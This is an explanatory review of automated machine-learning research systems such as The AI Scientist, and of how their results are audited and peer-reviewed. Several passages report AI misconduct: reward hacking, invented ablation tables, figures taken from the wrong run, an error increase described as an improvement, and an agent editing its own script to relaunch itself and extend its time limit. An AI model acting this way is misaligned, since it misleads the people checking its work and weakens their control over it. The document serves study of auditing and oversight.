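# Automated machine-learning research and the problem of auditing it

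## The research loop and what an audit must check

In automated machine-learning research, AI systems do the work of a machine-learning researcher. They read the literature, propose hypotheses, change code, run experiments and write up the results. Most of these systems are agents, meaning language models that act in steps and use tools such as a code editor, a terminal and web search. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools along with instructions, memory and checks. A research pipeline is a system that carries a question through several stages with little or no human work between them.

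Such pipelines produce findings faster than people can check them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in improving AI. They argue that once reports are easy to generate, the effort shifts to working out which evidence supports each statement and what the report ignored. An auditor does this by comparing a result with its artifacts (the code, data, logs and raw outputs behind it), whereas a reviewer often has only the paper.

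### One project from start to finish

A fictional researcher wants to train a small language model slightly better. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, in many small steps. These steps should lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The learning rate sets the size of the steps, and a learning-rate schedule is the rule for changing that size during training. A common one, the cosine schedule, smoothly lowers the rate from a high value to almost zero.

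The researcher reads the literature on schedules and finds hints that a long stretch at a constant learning rate does no harm. This suggests the hypothesis that a schedule with a flat stretch in the middle (the plateau schedule) will reach a lower loss than the cosine schedule in the same number of steps. The modification takes perhaps ten lines in the training script. The researcher then trains two models that differ only in their schedule, with the cosine model as the baseline.

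Researchers need to measure the outcome on text that the model has not trained on, since a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it. They therefore split their data into three sets. They use only the training data to adjust the weights, and they use the validation data to make choices along the way, such as how long the plateau should last. Our researcher tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. That version has an unfair advantage on the validation data, because the choice favoured whichever version happened to suit those texts. The final figure should therefore come from the test data, which nobody has used until then. Keeping the test data unused is difficult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, cites earlier work that documented "leakage", where information from the test data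 has entered training, in seventeen scientific fields.

Researchers compare their models with other people's on a benchmark, which is a shared task, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule.

Suppose the baseline ends at a loss of 3.354 and the plateau model at 3.348. The researcher now has to decide whether the new schedule is better. The computer draws the initial weights and the order of the data at random. A number called the random seed fixes those draws, and a different seed gives a slightly different model from the same recipe. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) includes a check of this effect on a model with 125 million weights. Three runs of a standard training method, differing only in the seed, ended at losses of 3.354, 3.348 and 3.348. The improvement in the hypothetical example is the same size as the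 difference between two of these runs.

Trying twenty versions makes the problem worse. The spread in that check corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.003. If twenty versions are all equally good and their losses are normally distributed with that spread, the lowest loss will on average be 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, again about 0.006. Test data offer limited protection, since a run that got lucky with its weights tends to do a little better on new text too. Training again with new seeds helps. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

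*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) measured this directly for schedules by ranking a large set of candidates using a hundred seeds, then ranking them again using fewer. With one seed, 41% of the original top hundred dropped out of the new top hundred. With ten seeds, 25% dropped out, and even when the ranking was repeated with a hundred seeds, 17% did.

In the last step, the write-up, the researcher chooses what to report. The paper will probably omit the nineteen discarded versions and a few crashed runs. A trace log, the step-by-step record of everything tried, would include them if someone kept one. If the plateau schedule looks like a success, it becomes the baseline for the next project, which makes the process a loop.

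### Pipelines that write papers and pipelines that chase scores

An AI system could take over the plateau project in two ways. A paper-writing pipeline is built to produce a manuscript, which people or other language models then review. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which went from idea to finished machine-learning paper for about $15. A score-seeking pipeline is built to improve a number and may never produce any prose. A program called an evaluator scores each candidate automatically. In autoresearch, for example, an agent edits training code and keeps the changes that lower the loss.

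Chen and colleagues find that results are strongest where a program does the evaluating. FunSearch, in which a language model proposes small programs and a computer runs and scores them, found new constructions for a problem in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve, built on the same principle, sped up parts of Google's own computing infrastructure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the systems have advanced beyond anyone's ability to verify them where novelty or importance must be judged.

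Good prose easily impresses reviewers. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had an automated reviewer score 75 papers from five AI research systems, including their own. On a scale from 1 to 4, the systems averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity and between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness.

Prose doesn't affect evaluators, but a system can raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task (reward hacking). One task in the same study was to arrange a data table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. One system's program moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but ruined the table.

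A score can also stop tracking its target without anybody cheating. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model with no human in the loop. Partway through, new candidates kept setting records on its internal score while their external results did not improve. The system then began counting a high internal score as evidence against a candidate, and it finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. This is encouraging, but the system could detect the problem only because it had an external score for comparison.

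### Before language models

People have wanted to automate discovery for about half a century. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician looked for mathematical concepts by generating and modifying small programs. Auditing was already a problem in 1984, when two critics, Ritchie and Hanna, complained that the program's actual techniques remained obscure despite its impressive output. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson combined two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other, one on the effects of fish oil on the blood and one on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and inferred that fish oil might help patients. Later programs automated the search for such unnoticed connections, which is known as literature-based discovery. The Robot Scientist Adam, from Ross King's group, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with laboratory robots, interpreted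 the results and started again. In 2009 it became the first machine credited with finding new scientific knowledge on its own. Within machine learning, Auto-WEKA (2013) searched over learning algorithms and their settings, and from 2017 neural architecture search did the same for network designs.

Ding and colleagues point out that Adam and the model-search programs had checks built in. Adam logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Auto-WEKA chose from a restricted set of options and had a score that a computer could verify. An agent built on a language model is not restricted in this way. It can take an idea from a paper written in ordinary English, change any line of a program, and write the argument for its own result. It can also change the code that measures its results, or report a number from the wrong run. The general ability to plan, use tools and criticise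 its own output doesn't guarantee that anybody has checked the result, so somebody has to add a check from outside.

### Four questions

For the plateau schedule, or any result like it, an audit has to answer these:

- Does the code carry out the method in the text?
- Did the experiments really produce the numbers?
- Does the comparison support the claim?
- Is the modification safe to build on?

The fact that code runs is weak evidence that it matches the paper's text. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that a generated program can execute without error and still implement the wrong algorithm. Suppose a mistake in the ten new lines prevents the plateau from starting. The script still finishes and prints a loss, and the paper describes a schedule that no model was trained on. Meng and colleagues found real cases, including a paper from their own system that described a solver using a language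 model to guide an evolutionary search. The submitted code was a fixed routing rule that never called a language model. Across the four outside systems, text and code agreed in 3 to 12 of each system's 15 papers. Language models made these judgments, people checked a sample, and part of one system's low score came from a poor fit with the tasks. The system with the lowest agreement had a paper-writing stage with no access to the code's logic.

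Checking this requires someone who understands both the method and the program to read the code, because a rerun can miss the fault. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent audit 36 accepted papers before publication. In repeat audits of ten of these papers, one agent recalculated a table from the supplied data and got the published values. It then read the code that had generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper. In three other runs, the agents followed the authors' instructions for reproducing the table and did not read that code.

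An auditor can check whether a paper's numbers are real by running its code again. When Meng and colleagues did this, the rerun confirmed the reported score in only 5 of 12 papers for two of the five systems. In one mismatch, the submitted code earned 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment with different code. Other mismatches had more innocent causes, either missing helper files or ordinary random variation. Telling these cases apart took manual investigation, so a failed rerun is seldom enough to settle whether a reported score is real.

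Auditors often have no practical way to rerun an experiment. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or trace logs that would let an outsider match a reported number to a run. Compute is also an obstacle. Dong and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each of 133 tables and figures, but fully reproducing 68 of them would have taken more time or resources than were available. Of the 48 checks that ran successfully, three found mismatched or incomplete results that the authors had to fix or explain.

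Accurately reported numbers from correct code can still fail to support the claim. The plateau schedule's advantage of 0.006 comes from an underpowered experiment, since one seed per schedule is too few to support the conclusion. The comparison may also have been unfair to the baseline, because the plateau schedule got twenty tuning attempts and the cosine schedule got one. *WSqD* (2026), which introduces a real schedule, is more careful. It repeats its comparison with three seeds and reports the spread for each schedule, which is at most about 0.01.

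Human researchers also often skip repeat runs, mainly because of cost. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls repeat runs with independent seeds uncommon in large comparisons and cites two 2026 papers that trained models of one to eight billion parameters once per method. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* repeated only its small runs, because a single large one took 120,000 steps. Yet in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly from seed to seed, even when the order of the training data stayed the same. An auditor can count seeds quickly, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the field would accept the baseline and whether the authors tuned it as hard as their own method.

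Finally, a lab may want to make the plateau schedule its default. Results from a small model and a short run are weak evidence about a large model and a long run, where the same schedule might make training unstable. The modification may also have broken something that nobody measured, such as the code that resumes an interrupted run. Every later experiment would then have the same fault, and comparisons between new methods would not reveal it because the baseline would have it too. Ding and colleagues use the term "audit debt" for a related problem in agents that store lessons from past experiments, where each reuse relies on a check made under different conditions. Clearing the debt means imagining where the change could fail and testing it there, which can take far more resources than the original experiment.

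### Who does the checking

Grading one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper can take a human expert tens of hours, while generating a paper can cost just $15. *Position* (2026), an essay on verifiability in machine learning, argues that routine checks of code against papers are unlikely because of reviewers' workload and the computing required, and suggests that automated reports could help. Some such tools already exist. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which reads the repository behind an AI-written paper, runs the code and collects evidence for or against the paper's claims.

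So far, automated auditors have shifted human work more than they have removed it. At the conference that Dong and colleagues studied, people approved every request before it went to an author. One reviewer had to withdraw a complaint about missing code after finding the calculation elsewhere in the repository. In three audits of the same 39 results, the agent asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of them.

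*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured an AI auditor's error rates on scientific code that had already been classified as correct or defective by numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective pieces and 19.8% of the correct ones, though a few flags on "correct" code pointed to real departures from the task description. Suppose a lab's agents write 1,000 pieces of code and 100 are defective. At those rates, the auditor flags about 240 pieces, which a person still has to read. About 62 of them are defective, and the auditor misses the other 38 defective pieces.

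## The AI Scientist: from literature search to peer review

The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed The AI Scientist, a pipeline that does research and writes papers about it, with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version, which built on code that people had written. A second version, which writes its own code from scratch, followed in April 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described both versions.

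The developers also submitted some of the AI Scientist's papers for peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise a conference or journal on whether to accept it. One paper passed. How much that proves depends on what the reviewers could see and how reliable their decisions are.

### The first version

The 2024 version began with one of three templates the team supplied, each a small working program that trained a simple model and plotted the results. One trained a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. Another trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, to reproduce two-dimensional shapes such as the outline of a dinosaur. The third was for studying grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a model's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples.

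The system kept an archive of ideas, starting with one or two written by people. In each round, a language model read the archive and proposed another idea, often a variation on an earlier one. Each entry had a title, an experiment plan and the model's own ratings out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. In the original design, the review scores of finished papers also went into the archive so that later ideas could build on earlier results. For the published runs, the team generated all the ideas in advance to save time, so the review scores could not influence them.

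The model that had proposed the ideas then checked whether they were new. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for similar work, and could refine its search for up to ten rounds. The system discarded ideas that were too close to existing work, but these were few. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four language models the team tried, 146 of 154 ideas passed as new.

For each remaining idea, the system planned up to five experiments and used Aider, an open-source coding assistant, to change the template. If a run crashed or took too long, Aider received the error message and had up to four more attempts. After each experiment, the system wrote notes in the style of a laboratory journal and revised the plan for the next one. It then wrote the paper section by section from the notes and graphs, ran up to 20 rounds of Semantic Scholar searches for works to cite, and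 cut repetition from the draft.

A run of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 51 ideas about diffusion models into 38 papers for about $250, while GPT-4o produced 16 for about $300. Overall, Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper.

### Errors in the early papers

Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the diffusion papers, which proposed splitting the model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The paper's main numbers matched the experiment logs exactly, but the code did not fully implement the method. The detail branch was supposed to receive an enlarged version of the input, but a bug discarded the enlargement. The paper also named the wrong graphics processors, since the system had no way of knowing which ones were used, and it reported a "3.3% improvement" where the error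 had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. The team noted that finding the real weaknesses took knowledge of the subject, and that their automated reviewer had caught only some of them.

Other papers had worse problems. Some of the language-modelling ideas let the model see part of the text it had to predict, which artificially lowered its measured error. An early version of the writing instructions always called for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. New instructions to report only observed results fixed this, but the team still advised against taking the papers' scientific content at face value.

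The system could edit any line of its experiment script, including the lines that restricted it. In one run it added a command that relaunched the script, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another it saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. The system was trying to get a program to finish and could edit the limit like any other line, so none of this required any intent to escape control. Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a sealed-off environment with restricted internet access and storage.

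In early 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested this version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They wrote a template for a recommender system, a program that predicts which films a user will like, and asked The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, for ways to save energy. The novelty filter passed all twelve ideas, ten from the system and two that the researchers had supplied. These included micro-batching, an established training technique, and "e-fold cross-validation", a recent method that already had papers on Semantic Scholar under exactly that name. The researchers suspect that the filter mostly matched keywords.

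Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system could not fix its own coding errors. Some of the others were wrong. One was supposed to compare four settings for the number of tests in e-fold cross-validation, a method that saves energy by testing a model fewer times. The code used the same setting throughout and did not rerun the baseline. The results showed e-fold cross-validation beating the baseline on accuracy, which the method's design rules out. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

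The seven finished papers cited a median of five works each, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and a finished manuscript still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Model fees were $6 per paper, but people also spent about 25 hours on the work, including 15 on the template. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still called the speed and price remarkable.

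Their test covered one small dataset, one template and a language model from May 2024, so it provides little evidence about what a pipeline could do with the models of late 2026. It is still useful because some of the errors were the kind that someone reading only the paper could easily miss.

### Tree search in place of templates

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. It starts by writing short research proposals, searching the literature as it does so instead of only afterwards. It then takes each project through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings such as the learning rate, running the main experiments, and running ablations.

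Within each stage, a language model writes several versions of the program, and the system runs them in parallel. If a program crashes, the system labels it "buggy". If it finishes, the system plots its results, and a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as missing legends or unclear labels. The system also labels a program "buggy" if its graphs are faulty. It then repairs some of the buggy programs and refines the most promising of the others. Each new version branches from an earlier one, so the record of the search forms a tree.

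At the end of a stage, a language model chooses the best program, and the next stage starts from that program. The system reruns the chosen experiments with different random seeds and reports the mean and the spread, which gives some protection against a lucky run.

However, a program labeled "non-buggy" may not do what the proposal described. In the version that Lu and colleagues describe in *Nature*, another language model comments on the code after each run, but a program can get the label regardless of those comments.

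The system now also drafts the whole paper in one go and then revises it. The image-reading model compares each figure with its caption and looks for duplicate figures. A complete project takes from a few hours to more than 15 hours.

### The Automated Reviewer

The last component, the Automated Reviewer, reviews the finished paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It produces five independent reviews, each with marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a recommendation to accept or reject. In a further call, the language model acts as the area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviewers, and combines the five reviews into one decision. In 2024 a review cost between $0.25 and $0.50.

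To test it, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. As a human baseline, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers. The table treats one committee's decisions as predictions of the other's.

| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
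|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one on accepted papers and one on rejected papers. The 2025 column is the fairer test because the language model's training data ended before those decisions. In that column, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy equals the human figure, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as people. They add that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

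The human committee and the Automated Reviewer differed in the kinds of error they made. The human committee turned down 83% of the papers that the other committee had rejected. The Automated Reviewer turned down only 48% of the rejected papers from 2025, slightly fewer than expected by chance, but made up for this by approving most of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Such a reviewer might suit a conference worried about missing good work, but it is a poor substitute for a human committee when the goal is to keep faulty results out of the literature.

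An AI reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the model and its settings. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Beel and colleagues found the 2024 reviewer very strict. It rejected all seven AI-written papers from their experiment and nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted. The one paper it accepted had been rejected by human reviewers. Its reviews of the AI-written papers made some fair criticisms but missed the serious faults in the experiments.

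The developers also used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress, by scoring papers that The AI Scientist produced with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to models released in mid-2025. Newer models earned higher scores, and release date accounted for about half of the variation. Longer tree searches also raised scores, although the averages in that comparison stayed around 3 to 4 out of 10. Papers produced with the most recent models came close, on average, to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. Sakana AI calls this a scaling law and expects future versions to be much more capable.

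Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the research they produce has very likely improved too, but the scores are weak evidence of how much. The reviewer sees the manuscript but not the code, and a stronger model also writes clearer prose and draws tidier graphs, so a higher score could come from better research, better writing or better graphs.

### The workshop trial

In 2025 the developers submitted papers for human review at an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, and they usually take preliminary work. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference that year.

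The conference leadership, the workshop organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia all approved the trial. The team submitted three manuscripts, and the workshop reviewed 43 in total. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the acceptance threshold. Sakana AI reports that this paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The other two scored below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because they had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated paper.

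No person edited the ideas, code or text of the three papers, but people selected heavily from what the system produced. Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas, then changed the instructions to favour practical applications and got about twenty more. They picked three of these ideas, ran the whole pipeline on each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each. According to the *Nature* paper, one of the criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea.

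The team compares this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but choosing promising projects and recognizing sound results is a large part of research taste, and in this trial people did both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of such systems, argues for reporting autonomy, human intervention, reproducibility and cost separately. Reported that way, the trial had no human editing but a great deal of human selection.

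The successful paper tested a way to help a small neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts in arithmetic expressions. The method penalised the network during training for large changes between its internal representations of successive symbols. The penalty did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. They asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on other kinds of networks and data.

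Yamada and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined the code. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set, which is a basic flaw in a paper about handling new combinations. The overlap might even have hidden a benefit of the penalty, because a network that has memorized the answers does well with or without the penalty. The team also found a misread graph and a figure in which one model clearly beat another, contrary to the text. The system's automatic checks on figures had not prevented either mistake.

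The paper was also vague about where it applied the penalty. The team worried that readers would think the penalty acted on the network's hidden states (its running memory of the sequence), when it acted on the representations of the input symbols. In one of the two published reviews, the reviewer made this mistake when summarizing the method and gave the paper a 7. The other reviewer gave it a 6 and chose a confidence rating that meant they had "quite likely" not understood central parts of the paper.

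The developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, a lack of rigour and inaccurate citations. They write that the system cannot yet meet workshop standards consistently, and that it is unclear whether AI systems can make great conceptual leaps. They expect much of this to improve quickly, but warn that confident errors have proved hard to eliminate and could keep people from relying on such systems. Controlled tests have since found further flaws in how the 2025 version does research.

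### What acceptance proves

One acceptance out of three is unsurprising at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, where three typical papers would average about two acceptances. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance, at least one of the three would be accepted about two times in three. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, and they left the success rate for later work.

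A single decision also depends on who happens to review the paper. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

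The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. They agreed least about the top papers, and when one committee picked a paper for a talk or a special mention, the other usually did not.

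Much of this comes from honest differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split the 2014 scores into a part that a paper's reviewers shared and a part particular to each reviewer, and found that the two were about equal. They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Review scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

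That finding suggests that an accepted paper is probably not terrible, so acceptance has some value as evidence. The finding may not carry over to AI-written papers, because people wrote the papers in both experiments. A person who botches a study often writes an unconvincing paper about it, but the early AI Scientist papers show that a language model can write a convincing paper about a study that failed.

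Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise another objection. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If the decisions were independent, a developer who submitted ten such papers would have an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, at a cost of $150 ($15 per paper). Weak AI-written papers might do worse than the average rejected human paper, but at that price the developer could submit more.

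The AI Scientist trial holds up fairly well against this objection and provides a well-documented existence proof. The team submitted to no other venue, fixed the number of submissions and reported both rejections. People chose among ideas and finished manuscripts before submission, and the developers disclosed that too.

In 2025, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. This is a higher standard than workshop acceptance. Intology reported the result itself, and Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the reviewers. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than the workshop paper of what a system can do alone, though it is stronger evidence of the quality an AI-assisted project can reach.

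Someone had to open the code to find the overlapping data in the workshop paper, so more consistent reviewing would not have exposed it. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. An auditor can therefore use the decision to answer at most one of the four questions, whether the comparison as described supports the claim.

### Conference workloads and venue rules

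Conferences were short of reviewers before AI systems could write papers. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021, when more than 8,000 people reviewed for it. Another leading conference, ICML, received 24,661 in 2026 (Voss, 2026, *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*). Recruiting is difficult even for small jobs. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of the best reviewers of past years, to assess 477 workshop proposals, and recruited 353 reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

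The first AI Scientist paper warned in 2024 that automatic submissions could overwhelm peer review. Higher volume also makes each review less informative, because conferences have to assign more papers to reviewers who are inexperienced or work on other topics.

Venues had few rules for fully automated research when the workshop trial took place. In early 2025 the ACM, a large publisher of computer-science conferences, allowed authors to use AI to generate text, images, tables and code, but its policy did not cover systems that conduct the research themselves. Beel and colleagues urged publishers to fill this gap and, for the time being, to refuse papers written entirely by AI. They also proposed that anyone publishing AI-generated research release full logs, including the abandoned runs. Sakana AI watermarks all papers from its system and recommends that others do the same, but a watermark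 cannot identify AI-generated papers whose authors leave it out.

Rules for reviewers have had little measurable effect so far. In 2026, ICML introduced policies on how reviewers may use language models. Voss describes a study of that year's submissions that found a difference in average scores of 0.002 points, and suggests that reviewers either ignored the rules or gained little from the help they were allowed. But average scores don't show whether the reviews became better or worse at catching errors. The same year, NeurIPS let authors declare what type of contribution they were making, including a negative result, and required reviewers to assess novelty by the standards of that type. The AI Scientist's successful paper would have fitted the negative-result category.

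The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has addressed undisclosed AI authorship more directly, by questioning authors it suspects. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives examples of the questions, such as what the paper's problem setting is, what a particular symbol stands for, and which part of the text supports a claim in the abstract. Some authors reportedly could not answer. Such questions take little effort to ask and can catch people who have not read their own submissions. They will not catch an author who has carefully read a machine-written paper and believes it, and they do not check the code or data.

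## Tests of research ideas written by AI

A bad paper from The AI Scientist could come from a poor idea or from a good idea that was badly coded. Researchers have separated these possibilities by testing AI-written ideas separately from the code. Experts have rated the ideas on paper, carried them out as research projects, and checked whether they were copied from earlier work. The best-known studies measured what language models from 2024 could do. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models.

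### How an idea generator works

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a simple idea generator that follows the usual steps. A user supplies a topic, such as making a language model's answers more factual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then searches Semantic Scholar and follows up references until it has 120 papers. It rates each paper from 1 to 10 and keeps the best as reading material.

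The same model then writes 4,000 short ideas on the topic. Its instructions include the titles and abstracts of ten of the papers, a few examples of good ideas, and the titles of its earlier ideas, which it is supposed not to repeat. The team wanted so many because they expected most to be poor and a few to be excellent.

The model still repeats itself, so a program converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discards any idea whose numbers are very close to those of an earlier one. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained. New ideas became rarer as the run went on, so a longer run would have added little.

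The model ranks the remaining ideas by comparing them two at a time in a five-round tournament. To test this ranker, the team converted 1,200 ICLR submissions from 2024 into proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the ranker picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

Each step can go wrong. The search can miss the one paper that already contains the idea, and a model that reads only abstracts may not learn how earlier methods work. The duplicate filter can keep the same idea twice if the descriptions differ enough. The ranker did much worse on new ideas than on conference papers. It was right 53.3% of the time when separating the ideas that experts rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study's first author also picked 49 ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the ranker picked.

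### Experts rate the ideas

For the comparison, 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, each wrote one idea. They had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. For each human idea, the generator supplied one on the same topic. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions without changing the model itself. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style so that reviewers could not recognise the AI ideas by their prose.

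Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also contributed their own, reviewed the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant in all three of the team's statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The AI ideas that the first author had picked by hand averaged 5.34 overall.

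The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas were the ones the generator ranked highest out of thousands. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more thorough.

The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether both halves put the same ideas at the top and bottom. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same measure gave 71.9% for full ICLR papers about language models. Reviewers' overall scores for ideas closely followed their excitement scores and had almost no correlation with their feasibility scores.

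### Researchers carry out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team then tested whether the highly rated ideas worked. They gave 43 researchers each a random idea from a topic they knew, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

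| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost points only on the overall score. The difference between these declines is statistically significant, and the advantage the AI ideas had on paper disappeared. The human ideas had higher final scores, but there were so few projects that this lead could be chance.

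Some of the fall may come from luck in the first round. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had first averaged an overall score of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for all 49 that the ranker chose in 2024. Scores that are high partly by luck tend to drop on a second measurement, which could account for up to half a point of the two-point fall.

Most of the rest seems to come from what reviewers could see. When they read only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they saw results, they noticed that the method barely beat a simple alternative, that obvious baselines were missing, or that the method cost too much to run. The AI ideas were also too ambitious for the three months allowed. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring. One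 relied on a dataset that did not exist. Leaving out the six ideas with human judges did not change the main result.

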